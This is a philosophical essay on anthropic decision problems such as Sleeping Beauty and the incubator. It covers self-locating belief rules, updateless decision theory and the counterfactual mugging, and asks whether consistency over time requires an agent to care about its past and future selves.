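# Reflective consistency and the derivation of selfish utility in anthropic decision problems

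## The betting cases and the terms they need

An anthropic decision problem is a choice that someone has to make without knowing how many copies of her exist, or which of the copies she is. In the simplest one, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people if it lands tails, in separate rooms that look the same from inside. Nobody existed before the toss. Each person created knows all of this and can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails.

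Suppose that one of these people cares only about her own money. What is the most she should pay?

The coin is fair, so 50 cents looks right. But tails creates twice as many buyers as heads, so if everyone buys, two thirds of the tickets sold over many tosses will be winners, which seems to justify paying up to 67 cents. Both prices have defenders, who can agree about the coin and the rooms but disagree about what it means to care only about oneself when there may be another person exactly like one. Their disagreement rests on a more general question of whether an agent whose choices fit together over time has to care about its past and future selves, or whether that concern is something extra that it may lack.

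### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

The best-known problem of this family, Sleeping Beauty, concerns belief and involves no bet. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. The two wakings feel exactly alike, and nobody tells her the day. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads?

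*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) sets out two answers. One is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty, who knew she would wake, has learned nothing. The other is 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings follow heads. Elga defended 1/3 with an argument that needs neither repetitions nor bets. If Beauty learned that the coin had fallen tails, she would have no reason to think it was Monday rather than Tuesday, so she should consider tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday equally likely. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they could toss the coin after that waking. If she learned that it was Monday, the toss might therefore still lie ahead, and her credence in heads should be 1/2, which makes heads-and-Monday as likely as tails-and-Monday. All three possibilities are then equally likely, and the coin falls heads in only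 one of them, so her credence in heads should be 1/3.

Elga pointed out that this answer has the odd consequence that a perfectly rational person can foresee a change in her own beliefs. On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday, although nothing will surprise her in between and her memory will still be intact. This leaves open whether her choices can remain consistent with her plans.

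The machine case comes from Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which calls the machine "the incubator". The people it creates are in dark rooms and differ only in the colour of their beards, which they cannot see. In Bostrom's version, heads makes two people. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) swaps the labels, so that tails means two wakings in the waking case and two people in the machine case. It also adds the ticket, which each person may buy on waking or being created.

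Sleeping Beauty differs from the similar-looking incubator case because it begins on Sunday, with one person who knows exactly who she is and what day it is. She can work out what she would like her later selves to pay, and might even find a way to hold them to it. The incubator case has no such person, so any argument that starts from what the buyer would have wanted in advance needs a further assumption. Much of the dispute about selfish prices is over which assumption to make.

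### What to believe on waking

Most of the literature on anthropic belief uses one of two rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who might exist. SSA also needs a "reference class", the set of observers who count, but here it is enough to include the people who wake or come into existence in the experiment.

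Someone who follows SSA assigns 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails, then splits the tails half evenly between the two people or days that tails would bring. Someone who follows SIA gives equal weight to the three positions she might occupy, because each had the same objective chance, 1/2, of containing someone.

| Position on waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
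| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Tails in all** | **1/2** | **2/3** |

Elga's answer is the one in the SIA column. Both columns have awkward consequences. If Beauty follows SSA and then learns that it is Monday, she has to drop the Tuesday row and rescale the rest, so her credence in tails falls to 1/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. If she follows SIA, her credence in tails rises to 2/3 merely because she is awake. Bostrom argued for SSA and against SIA. He defined SIA a little differently, as a preference for hypotheses with many observers that is added to SSA, but his definition gives the same numbers in these cases.

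Armstrong used the incubator example to show that long-run frequencies do not decide between the rules, because we must first decide whether to count people or tosses. If the incubator runs a million times and everybody guesses tails, two thirds of the people will be right. But if we score each toss by the average success of the people it produced, guessing tails is right half the time, the same as guessing heads.

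A buyer whose credence in tails is p, and who counts only her own ticket, breaks even when p(1 − x) = (1 − p)x, that is, when the price x equals p. Her break-even price is therefore 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA. On tails, her double reasons identically and also buys a ticket. If she counts that ticket along with her own, her break-even price rises to 2/3 under SSA and 4/5 under SIA. Someone who pays 2/3 may therefore hold either view about the coin. The price she will pay depends on her credence, on whose winnings matter to her, and on how far she considers herself responsible for her double's choice. Armstrong responded by setting anthropic probabilities aside, keeping only the coin's ordinary chance of 1/2, and asking directly which decision is correct.

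### Preferences with "I" in them

That approach relies more on the buyer's preferences, so it matters exactly how she states them. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who each want the best for "my country". They phrase their preferences identically, but if they come from different countries, they may want opposite things. A preference of this kind, stated with "I", "here" or "now", is *indexical*. "I want more money for me" is also indexical. In the incubator case, if the coin lands tails, two people hold this preference in the same words, but each wants the money for herself.

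Other preferences can be stated without such words. A woman who wants as many orphans as possible to have a home can rank whole histories of the world without knowing where in them she stands, and a perfect copy of her would give the same ranking. Such an agent has a *world-determined utility function*, a term from Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). The only requirement is that the agent and her copies would agree on how good a given world is, so the preference need not be kind. Armstrong's examples in his first version include someone whose life's goal is to drown kittens.

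The contrast can be made exact with *centred worlds*, each of which is a possible world together with a marked individual and a marked time. Elga used them to describe Beauty's uncertainty about what day it is. A world-determined utility function gives the same utility to any two centred worlds that share a possible world, while an indexical preference can rank them differently.

A person can be selfish towards strangers but neutral among her own copies. She may want a chocolate bar for herself rather than for Cinderella, yet not care whether she or her copy eats it. For this bet, Armstrong classes such a person with the altruists.

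### Consistency and the counterfactual mugging

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, judging by its present preferences, it would not want to change how it will decide later. The first version of Armstrong's paper has an axiom to this effect: if an agent has the same knowledge and preferences at two times, the earlier self will never give up anything of value to change the later self's decision. The usual reason for wanting reflective consistency is that a trader who can foresee a shift in someone's preferences can profit by dealing with her once before the shift and once after.

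The standard test is a puzzle from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what people will do, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, then asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. Omega will never return, and nothing else depends on what you do.

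Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½(−$100) + ½($10,000) = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Someone who heard of the game before the toss would want to *precommit*, which means to do something beforehand that removes the later choice or makes it costly. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks and you refuse. In his story you have no chance to precommit, because you learn of the game and the result at the same time.

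The two leading theories of rational choice are causal and evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists choose the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theorists choose the act that would be the best news. According to the wiki entry *updateless decision theory*, both refuse Omega when they meet it, though they would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. They would like to change how they will later decide, so they are not reflectively consistent by the definition above.

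*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) grew out of cases like this. Dai (2009) first stated it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describing the agent as a program and the worlds it cares about as larger programs that call it at various points. When the agent receives an observation, it chooses the response that would give the best result across all the worlds, each with its original weight, instead of ruling out the worlds that the observation excludes and rescaling the rest. In Nesov's puzzle, the heads world keeps its weight of one half even after Omega has announced tails, so the agent pays.

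*SUDT*, a forum post by Benja (2014), states the idea in a few lines. It starts with a list of possible worlds w, each with a prior probability P(w), and a list of the situations in which the agent might have to act. A policy π assigns an action to every situation. Each world and policy together yield an outcome o(w, π), which has a utility u. The agent follows the policy that maximizes the sum of P(w) · u(o(w, π)) over all worlds. This sum does not depend on which world the agent is actually in.

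Whether paying is the better policy depends on how likely you are to meet Omega rather than a being that rewards refusal. A reader of Nesov's post invented such a being, No-mega, who makes no request and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega with its coin, the expected value of paying is $4,950(1 − p) and that of refusing is $10,000p, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33.

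An agent can also refuse Omega for reasons unrelated to updating. In the discussion under *SUDT*, a reader described an agent who does not care what happens in worlds that he is not in. Once Omega has spoken, that agent knows which world he is in, and the best action under the formula, given his utilities, is the one that is best for that world. Benja accepted the point and replied that an agent's values are part of the problem and that a decision theory is not meant to constrain them. A refusal may therefore result from how an agent reasons or from what she wants, and we cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

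The last term concerns the two people on tails. They are identical and hear identical offers, so they will reason their way to the same answer. Even if they decide by a private lottery, both will choose the same odds. Armstrong calls decisions *linked* when a restriction like this limits which combinations can occur. In these cases, either everyone buys or everyone refuses. Dai expressed the same idea in terms of programs, where fixing one program's output also fixes the output of any logically equivalent program.

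### The prices for total and average utilitarians

Linked decisions and the coin's ordinary probability are enough to determine what some buyers would pay for a ticket. Armstrong assumes that utility is linear in money. He also has a machine without feelings sell the tickets, because a thorough altruist would otherwise have to consider the seller's money too.

Take first a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains. If everyone pays x, the single buyer on heads loses x, and on tails two buyers gain 1 − x each. She breaks even where

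½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 0, so x = 2/3.

An average utilitarian divides the gains by the number of people. On tails the average gain is 1 − x, however many people share in it, and she breaks even where

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = 0, so x = 1/2.

At a price of 60 cents, the total utilitarian expects to gain 10 cents and buys, while the average utilitarian expects to lose 10 cents and refuses. The woman with the orphans behaves like the total utilitarian, because on tails her cause receives the profits from two tickets.

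The average utilitarian's break-even price is 1/2 only if she averages over just the people in the experiment. If she also cares about n bystanders, the price becomes 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 4/7 with one bystander, about 0.65 with ten, and approaches 2/3 as n grows. Armstrong noticed that this matches an old objection to SSA, that its answer depends on the choice of reference class.

The total utilitarian bets as though tails had probability 2/3, and the average utilitarian bets as though it had probability 1/2. Both calculations use the coin's objective chance, without SSA or SIA, so the two bettors differ only in their preferences.

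For Sleeping Beauty the derivation is complete. She calculates the price on Sunday, and since her later selves have the same aims, consistency requires them to use the same price on Monday and Tuesday. In the incubator case nobody exists beforehand to do the calculation, so Armstrong needs a further principle that the right decision would be the same if an original Beauty had existed and the machine had then copied her or not, depending on the coin. For people with shared aims that seems mild. He conceded in his first version that some readers would still find it too strong, since it assumes that adding an extra copy makes no difference, in a field where the number of copies is at issue.

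None of this yet gives a price for the woman who cares only about her own money. Armstrong's consistency axiom applies to selves with the same preferences, which selfish copies lack for the same reason the two nationalists do. On Sunday, Beauty may want both Monday's and Tuesday's winnings because all of them will be hers, but on waking she may not care about a day she will never remember. Whether she is then inconsistent or just wants something different depends on whether consistency requires concern for one's other selves.

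Even if Beauty must care about all her wakings, selfishness alone does not determine the price she should pay. She could add up the winnings from her wakings and pay 2/3, or average them and pay 1/2. The woman in the incubator case also has to name a price, but she has no Sunday self to be consistent with.

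## The view that consistency requires caring about one's past and future selves

Someone who takes a small pleasure today in exchange for a pain tomorrow that far outweighs it seems to be making a mistake. If this is a mistake of reasoning and not just an unusual taste, then anyone who reasons well must care about her future selves, and Beauty cannot ignore Tuesday's winnings when she wakes on Monday. Some philosophers have argued for this from what it is to have a reason, and others from what happens to people whose preferences change from day to day.

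### Sidgwick and Nagel on prudence

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic statement of prudence in *Methods of Ethics* (1907): "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." The words "as such" matter because Sidgwick objected only to giving a moment less weight because of its date. A pleasure next year may still count for less because it is less certain, and a week ten years from now may count for more because one will be better able to enjoy it.

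Sidgwick reached the principle of equal concern for all parts of one's life by treating a person's good as a total, whose parts she enjoys at different times. If she wants the largest total, it does not matter when each part comes. He then reasoned in the same way that each person's good is part of the total good of everyone, and that a rational being should aim at that total. He considered both principles as self-evident as the axioms of mathematics.

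This comparison can also count against prudence. In a later chapter, Sidgwick imagined an egoist who asks why he should sacrifice his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. Sidgwick replied that if this question is fair, it is also fair to ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later, or care more about his own future feelings than about other people's. The question is hardest for followers of David Hume, who held that the permanent self is a fiction and that a person is only a series of experiences. They must explain why one part of the series should care more about another part than about a different series. Sidgwick did not press the question, because common sense does not ask people to justify looking after themselves.

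Sidgwick's argument for prudence assumes that a person already wants the best total for her whole life. He admitted that no proof can persuade an egoist who says only that his own happiness is his ultimate end. Someone who says only that her present happiness is her ultimate end seems equally impossible to refute.

In *The possibility of altruism*, Nagel (1970) tried to show that a person who does not care about her future self is inconsistent. He was arguing against the view, associated with Hume, that every reason to act depends on a desire one has now. On that view, a woman who knows she will be hungry tomorrow, but does not care about it today, has no reason to buy food today. She may even have a reason to do something now that she will later have a reason to undo. Nagel thought this absurd and traced the absurdity to how such a person thinks about time.

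If a person will judge tomorrow that she has a reason to eat, her judgment will imply the tenseless judgment that there is a reason for her to eat on that date. The tenseless judgment is already true today, and she can accept it now. If it would move her to act tomorrow, it should move her to prepare today, since only the tense will change overnight. If she accepts that she will have the reason but gives it no weight until then, she is treating her future as less real than her present and failing to see the present as merely one time among others.

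Nagel's argument assumes that reasons have a force that does not depend on present desires, which his opponent denies. It also assumes that the person who deliberates today is the same person who eats tomorrow, so that tomorrow's reason will be her own. If both assumptions hold, the argument applies to Beauty despite the drug. Forgetting Monday does not make Tuesday any less real, and if the woman who wakes on Tuesday is still Beauty, her reasons on Tuesday already count on Monday. The two people the incubator creates on tails are different people from the start, so the argument for prudence gives neither of them a reason to care about the other.

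Nagel then used prudence as the model for arguing that each of us is merely one person among others and must therefore give weight to other people's reasons. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the best-known modern critique of the theory that each person should aim at what is best for herself. Parfit noticed how hard it is to accept Nagel's argument for prudence and resist the one about other people. According to a reader's comment under *incompletely relative rationality* (2005), a philosophy blog post, Parfit thought the best defence of prudence is that a mere difference in when something happens is not a difference in its quality, but the same could be said of a mere difference in whom it happens to.

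This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive a *selfish* utility function this way. If Beauty accepts the argument in full, she will care about strangers for the same reason she cares about her Tuesday self. Nagel later gave up his conclusion about altruism. A defender of selfish prudence can do the same, but then has to explain why the boundary between two people matters when the one between two days does not.

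Parfit also considered the reply that regret provides the explanation, since I will regret what I do to my future self, while a stranger's suffering may never trouble me. His character Proximus cares less about a benefit or harm the further in the future it lies. When a harm he neglected arrives, Proximus may well regret the bias he had in the distant past. But he never regrets his present bias, which is the one he acts on.

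### How a trader profits from a predictable change

Exploitation arguments look more promising because they concern one person's losses. Suppose a woman owns a ticket to a Friday concert. On Monday she would sell it for anything over $20, but by Thursday she would pay up to $50 for it. A trader who foresees this buys the ticket for $25 on Monday and sells it back to her for $45 on Thursday. She ends up with the same ticket and $20 less, although she was glad to make each trade at the time.

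Armstrong used this threat to motivate his consistency axiom in *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (Armstrong 2011), a forum post that presents part of the first version of his paper.

If the woman with the ticket foresees Thursday's trade, and already cares on Monday about how much money she will have at the end of the week, she will refuse to sell. The trader can profit only if she does not foresee the trade or does not care about the money she will lose. A stronger argument would need a case in which she foresees the result, dislikes it, and still makes both trades.

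### Dougherty's pain pump

Dougherty (2011) constructed such a case in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*. It concerns "time-biased" people, who prefer their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future. Most of us are like this, and Parfit used a hospital story to suggest that it is not irrational. In Dougherty's version of the story, a patient will have either a painful four-hour operation on Tuesday or a painful two-hour operation on Thursday, and will then forget it for several days. When she wakes on Wednesday, she knows the date but not whether she has had the long operation or still has the short one to come. Most people in her position would hope to have had the long one already.

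On Monday, when both operations were still ahead, the same patient would have hoped for the short one. Her preference has predictably reversed, but this seems harmless, because nobody can move a pain into the past. Dougherty suggested that she might still act on her preference by buying insurance.

Dougherty's argument therefore depends on the patient being averse to risk. A risk-averse person might exchange a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying $20 or nothing for one with an even chance of paying $10.90 or $8.90. The second ticket pays ten cents less on average, but the gap between its two possible outcomes is smaller. Dougherty assumed that the patient will always accept some small increase in her expected pain to narrow such a gap.

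He then added an hour of surgery to both courses of treatment. The patient has an even chance of each:

- The early course is four hours of pain on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday.
- The late course is three hours of pain on Thursday.

On Monday, the early course is the worse outcome, with five hours of pain compared with three on the late course. The hospital offers her a pill, Help Early, which works only if she takes it that day. It will shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late course. The pill adds one minute to her expected pain, but she takes it because it narrows the gap between the two outcomes from two hours to one.

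On Wednesday any pain from Tuesday is over, and she no longer counts it. The late course is now the worse outcome because it has more pain still to come. The hospital offers a second pill, Help Late, which adds 30 minutes to Thursday's pain on the early course and removes 30 minutes on the late course. The pill leaves her expected pain unchanged and again narrows the gap between the courses by an hour, so she takes it too. Whichever course she is on, the two pills together have given her one extra minute of pain and no benefit.

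| Pills taken | Thursday's pain, early course | Thursday's pain, late course | Gap as she sees it on Monday | Gap as she sees it on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 h | 3 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| Help Early only | 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 1 h | 3 h |
| Help Late only | 1 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min | 3 h | 1 h |
| Both | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 2 h | 2 h |

When she is offered Help Early on Monday and Help Late on Wednesday, each pill narrows the gap by an hour, whether or not she takes the other. On both days she would rather take neither pill than both, but knowing from the start that she will take both does not help her, because she never gets to choose between those two options. By Wednesday she has already taken Help Early and can choose only between taking that pill alone and taking both. As Dougherty pointed out, her preferences on the two days form a prisoner's dilemma, in which two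 people each do what is better for themselves whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The argument requires both risk aversion and time bias. Without risk aversion, it fails at the first step, because a patient who cared only about her expected pain would refuse Help Early, which adds a minute to that pain. She would also have no reason to want Help Late, which leaves her expected pain unchanged. Without time bias, a risk-averse patient would still count Tuesday's pain on Wednesday and would see that Help Late widens the gap between her possible totals. She would refuse it and keep the lower risk that she gained from Help Early on Monday.

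One could therefore blame the risk aversion instead. Dougherty left this open, but he noted that if it were always irrational to give something up to reduce risk, it would be irrational to buy fire insurance from a company that expects to make a profit. Forbidding only some such trades would require a principle for deciding which ones. One could also allow time bias and risk aversion separately but forbid the combination, just as we allow each of three preferences but forbid holding all three when they form a cycle. But we can see what is wrong with cyclic preferences, and Dougherty could find no independent reason to object to combining time bias with risk aversion.

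Another reply is that the patient's only fault is that she cannot bind herself. If she could make sure on Monday that she would refuse Help Late, she would avoid the loss. Dougherty answered that this reply would also excuse circular preferences. A woman who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla and vanilla to chocolate will pay a trader for a series of swaps that leaves her with the flavor she started with, and she too could avoid the loss by binding herself. Most philosophers take her losses to show that her preferences are irrational, although Dougherty allowed that these philosophers might be wrong.

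The most relevant reply for Beauty is that rationality governs only the preferences a person has at one time. People's politics may change as they age, and nobody considers this irrational. Dougherty answered that a person whose politics have changed no longer endorses her old views, whereas the time-biased patient endorses both of her conflicting preferences throughout. On Monday she already thinks it right to stop caring about Tuesday's pain once it is over. He argued that a person who endorses the preferences she has at different times should act as one agent over time. His argument could also apply to Beauty if she believes, on Sunday and at every waking, that it is fine to disregard a day she cannot remember.

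That answer assumes that one agent persists through all these days. Dougherty conceded that if the agent's successive stages were different agents, none of them would be irrational for failing to align their preferences. He found this view of persons implausible but did not argue against it. With some hesitation, he concluded that time bias is irrational, though he admitted that it is strange to be indifferent between a root canal that is over and one that starts in a minute. His argument gives a practical reason to care about one's past self, but a Humean would question its assumption that a person is unified over time.

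### Sunday's plan and the later wakings

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) solves the betting cases partly with a principle of consistency over time, which he calls "anthropic diachronic consistency". It states that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future self will not remember the commitment or will have different preferences. She might put money in escrow, announce her plan in public, or tie herself to a mast as Ulysses did. She can also change her own motives, if she is able to, or simply decide to be consistent and make the effort.

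Suppose Beauty, like the woman with the orphans, wants money only for a cause. On Sunday she plans to buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar, and the price turns out to be 60 cents. When she wakes, she might reason that tails has a probability of one half, so her ticket will lose ten cents on average. If she therefore refuses to buy, the cause will miss out on the plan's expected gain of ten cents. Committing herself on Sunday ensures that she will buy.

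The commitment she makes on Sunday binds her at both wakings. She remembers Sunday on both days, but by Tuesday she has forgotten Monday, so nothing she resolves on Monday can bind her on Tuesday. Her choices match because she follows the same plan on both days.

Armstrong's 2011 axiom applied only if the earlier and later selves had the same knowledge and preferences. A comment under *Anthropic Decision Theory III* objected that Beauty may have new information when she wakes, which would justify choosing differently. Another comment suggested that the axiom should cover "conditional decisions", or rules for what to do given each piece of information one might receive. Beauty can choose such a rule on Sunday without first settling what she will learn about the coin from waking up. The 2017 principle does not mention having the same knowledge.

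It does keep the condition about preferences, and Armstrong says in a footnote that selfish copies fail to meet it even if they are the same agent at different times. He says it is not obvious that Beauty on Monday would give up one chocolate to have three on Tuesday. If she would not, his principle does not require her to. So he does not hold that consistency requires caring about one's other selves.

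Someone who holds this view can reply that the exception exempts the people exploitation arguments are about. On Sunday, Beauty would rather have three chocolates on Tuesday than one on Monday, but she can foresee that on Monday she will eat the one. She would like to change how she will decide, so she is not reflectively consistent. The difference between her Sunday and Monday preferences does not prevent her from making a commitment. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want something else once he heard the Sirens. Armstrong's own argument for his principle begins with agents whose preferences predictably change, and selfish Beauty is one of them.

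Even Armstrong thinks that a selfish agent must care about some of her future. He writes that if she did not value a sufficiently close future version of herself, we could not say that she reaches decisions, or even that she is an agent. This is plausible, because the results of a choice always come after it. But the argument supports concern only for the near future, and it leaves open whether a day that follows a dose of an amnesia drug is near enough.

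### The egoist with a shared past self

An imaginary egoist in a forum discussion went further and defined selfishness by the connection between past and future selves. Beluga, playing devil's advocate, introduced the egoist in the discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (Beluga 2014), a post about the incubator. Another participant had described a selfish person in cell B as someone who wants as much money as possible in cell B, however the coin lands. The egoist objected that if the coin had landed the other way, the person in cell B might have been someone else. The egoist sees no reason to care about that person's money just because they would have occupied the same cell.

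The egoist would nevertheless pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging. He regards the payment as a transfer from his possible self on tails to his possible self on heads, which increases their combined fortune. Both are possible descendants of one past self and are equally connected to that self. The people in the incubator share no past self. He therefore feels no closer to the person who might have been in his cell than to the person who may be in the other one, and he refuses to pay more than 50 cents for the ticket. He says the connection between his past and future selves "is exactly what specifies my selfish goals".

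On this account, the connection between an egoist's past and future selves that makes consistency over time possible also settles whose money counts as his. The preference "I want more money for me" leaves open whether "me" includes the person he would have been if a coin had landed differently. The egoist includes everyone who continues the same past self, even those in a world he now knows is not actual. Armstrong's principle does not settle this question, since it takes the agent's preferences as given and lets her act on them later.

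The word "exactly" makes the egoist's claim even stronger, because it implies that nothing except a shared past can make another person's money his. The mugging does not support this implication. His reason to pay there is that his past self would have wanted him to. That reason is missing in the incubator, but he might have another reason to identify with someone exactly like him. The participant who had described the selfish person in cell B also objected to the positive half of the claim, replying that the argument is only a special case of reflective consistency and does not by itself imply any kind of selfishness.

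Beluga did not endorse the speech, and asked whether the egoist was mistaken or whether the everyday idea of selfishness has no single meaning in such cases. If the egoist is right, Armstrong's selfish Beauty has misunderstood her own interests. On this view, her Monday and Tuesday selves are both continuations of the woman who fell asleep on Sunday, so the money she wins on either day is hers, whether or not she remembers winning it.

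## The view that consistency only preserves preferences already held

If the egoist's critic is right, someone can be perfectly consistent over time without caring about her later selves. Consistency would then be like the duty to keep promises, which doesn't determine what to promise. The critic gave no proof, but one is easy to construct from the formula behind updateless decision theory.

### A consistent agent for every utility function

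Take any world-determined utility function U and an agent who has it from the start. As in Benja's formula, she gives each policy π the value

V(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π),

which weights the utility of each possible world w by its prior probability. As long as the number of policies is finite, at least one of them has the highest value. Suppose that she adopts such a policy and keeps U.

If she asks on a later day whether to switch to another policy, she will use the same worlds, probabilities and U as before, so she will get the same values and find no better policy. She can foresee this on the first day, so she has no reason to pay to change her later decisions and is therefore reflectively consistent.

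The reasoning works for any utility function U. U could count everyone's happiness, the number of drowned kittens, or only the chocolates that Beauty eats on one particular Monday. A consistent agent could have any of these utility functions, so consistency alone does not rule any of them out. It limits which preferences an agent may have later, given her current ones, but does not limit what her current preferences may be.

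The agent in the proof keeps her original probabilities even after she has seen which world she is in. This may look like a trick, since most people revise their probabilities as they learn, but in ordinary life it makes no difference to her choices. If her response to an observation matters only in the worlds where she makes that observation, she can group the worlds by what she will observe in them and maximize V by choosing the best response for each group separately. Someone who revised her probabilities would choose the same responses. The two methods lead to different choices in cases like the counterfactual mugging, where what she would do on tails affects what she receives on heads.

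### One chocolate on Monday or three on Tuesday

Armstrong's chocolate example is a good test if we leave out the coin and the drug. A woman can have one chocolate on Monday or three on Tuesday, and she will remember everything. If she values the total number of chocolates she eats, she waits, eats three on Tuesday, and has no regrets.

Now suppose that she values only the chocolates she eats on that Monday. She takes the one. On Tuesday she has nothing to eat, but she still values only Monday's chocolate, so she does not wish that she had waited. Her preference refers to a named person and a date, without "I" or "now", so it is world-determined and the proof applies to it. Nagel would object that she fails to see Tuesday as equally real. That criticism may be fair, but she has no wish to change how she will decide.

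A second woman, who has an indexical preference for "pleasure now", also takes the one chocolate on Monday, but on Tuesday "now" means Tuesday, and she wishes she had waited.

A trader cannot sell her the same chocolate back and forth, because she has eaten Monday's chocolate by the time she would want to exchange it. Her change of preference can still hurt her if she needs a loan. Suppose that both women will receive one chocolate on Tuesday, and that a lender who is an excellent judge of character gives a chocolate on Monday to anyone who will hand over Tuesday's in return. The woman who values only Monday's chocolate does not mind giving up Tuesday's, and she gets the loan only because she will repay it.

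The woman who wants pleasure now would keep Tuesday's chocolate when the time came. The lender foresees this and turns her down. If a notary offers on Monday to enforce the debt for a tenth of a chocolate, she therefore accepts, and she ends up with nine tenths of a chocolate on Monday and none on Tuesday. The other woman also has none on Tuesday, but she has a whole chocolate on Monday.

On Monday neither woman cares about Tuesday, but only the one whose aim changes from day to day has to pay the notary. She could avoid the fee by learning to value every day's chocolate or by continuing to value Monday's for the rest of her life. Similarly, Dougherty's patient with the two pills would be equally safe if she always counted Tuesday's pain or if she never counted it, even on Monday.

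### How little concern for the future is enough

A woman who cares only about one Monday is very strange, and by Tuesday she has nothing left to want. A defender of prudence might suspect that the argument works only for people like her, and that anyone with a more ordinary interest in her own life must care about all of it.

Economists have studied more ordinary cases for decades. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains their results with chocolates that a person must eat on the day she receives them. Her *discount function* gives the value today of a chocolate on some later day. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if she discounts in the same way every day, a trader can exploit her unless her discount between two dates depends only on how far apart they are. If she meets this condition, a chocolate n days away is worth βⁿ chocolates to her today, with the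 same β every day.

Consistency does not determine the value of β. If β is 1, she has the equal concern for all times that Sidgwick demanded. If β is 1/2, three chocolates tomorrow are worth one and a half today, so she waits for them. If β is 1/4, they are worth only three quarters of a chocolate, so she takes the one on Monday. The two choices are equally good when β is 1/3. Even if she valued tomorrow's chocolate at a thousandth of today's, a trader could not profit from a change in her preferences.

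Someone with a β of 1/4 is impatient but otherwise normal. Each day she cares most about that day, but she stays consistent because the rate at which she trades off any two future days doesn't change as they approach. Consistency is compatible with almost any degree of concern for her later selves, from full to negligible.

### Why "I" but not "now"

The woman who takes Monday's chocolate acts in line with the *present-aim theory*, which Parfit examined in *Reasons and Persons*. It holds that a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils the aims she has at the time. In the simplest version, those aims can be anything. Parfit preferred a critical version, in which some aims can be irrational in themselves and reason may require others.

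Parfit used the present-aim theory against the self-interest theory, which holds that each person should aim at whatever makes her own life as a whole go best. A self-interest theorist is neutral about times, since she gives no part of a life more weight because of its date, but she is partial about persons, since she gives her own life more weight than anyone else's. Parfit thought this combination hard to defend, and he pressed the question that Sidgwick had only raised about the egoist. A moralist who is impartial about both times and persons has a more uniform position, and so does a present-aim theorist who allows partiality about both.

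The argument from consistency supports Parfit here. Consistent agents can have utility functions that count only Beauty's pleasure, only Monday's pleasure, or only Beauty's pleasure on Monday. A self-interest theorist who wants to count exactly one whole life therefore needs some other reason for doing so. The argument doesn't support the present-aim theorist in general either, since the woman who wants pleasure now does what best fulfils her aims on each day, yet she is the one who pays the notary.

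Parfit also suggested a reason for caring less about the distant future. A person shares fewer memories, beliefs and hopes with her self in thirty years than with her self tomorrow, and she may care less about selves she is less connected to, as she cares less about a stranger than about a close friend. Pettigrew finds that this fits how he feels about his own future, but he discusses an objection from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Some connections, such as the memory of scratching one's nose, fade within minutes, while others last for years. Connection therefore drops steeply at first and then levels off, and concern that followed it would not decline exponentially.

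The problem appears as two dates get closer. Suppose that on Monday a woman feels nearly as close to her Saturday self as to her Friday self, and values Saturday's chocolate at nine tenths of Friday's. By Thursday the difference between the two days matters more to her, and she values Saturday's chocolate at only half of Friday's. On Monday she prefers ten squares on Saturday to seven on Friday, because the ten are worth nine of Friday's to her, and she pays a little to swap the seven for the ten. On Thursday the ten are worth only five of Friday's, so she pays a little to swap back. She has then paid twice and has the same seven squares on Friday that she could have had without paying.

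Pettigrew replies that a person has no reason to discount in the same way every day, because days differ. The morning after her child is born, she will retain much more of the previous day than she would of an ordinary Tuesday. But he concedes that a person whose days are all alike would discount in the way Ahmed describes and would be open to exploitation. If Ahmed is right that this makes her irrational, selfish concern cannot always follow the strength of a person's connection to her later selves.

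### Whether exploitation shows irrationality

Pettigrew rejects the last step. In his example, a friend offers him a spare ticket to one of two musicals that evening, *Hamilton* or *In the Heights*. In the morning he prefers *Hamilton* and pays a little to get that ticket instead of the free one for *In the Heights*. In the afternoon his preference reverses, and he pays again to switch to the ticket he could have had for nothing.

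He lost money, but he had no particular reason to expect this pair of offers. The preferences that would have prevented the loss would also serve him worse in other situations. If he had preferred *In the Heights* all day, he would have kept his money. But with that preference, if his friend had offered him the choice only once, in the morning, he would have picked the show he actually wanted less at the time. No other set of preferences does better in every situation by the standards he actually has.

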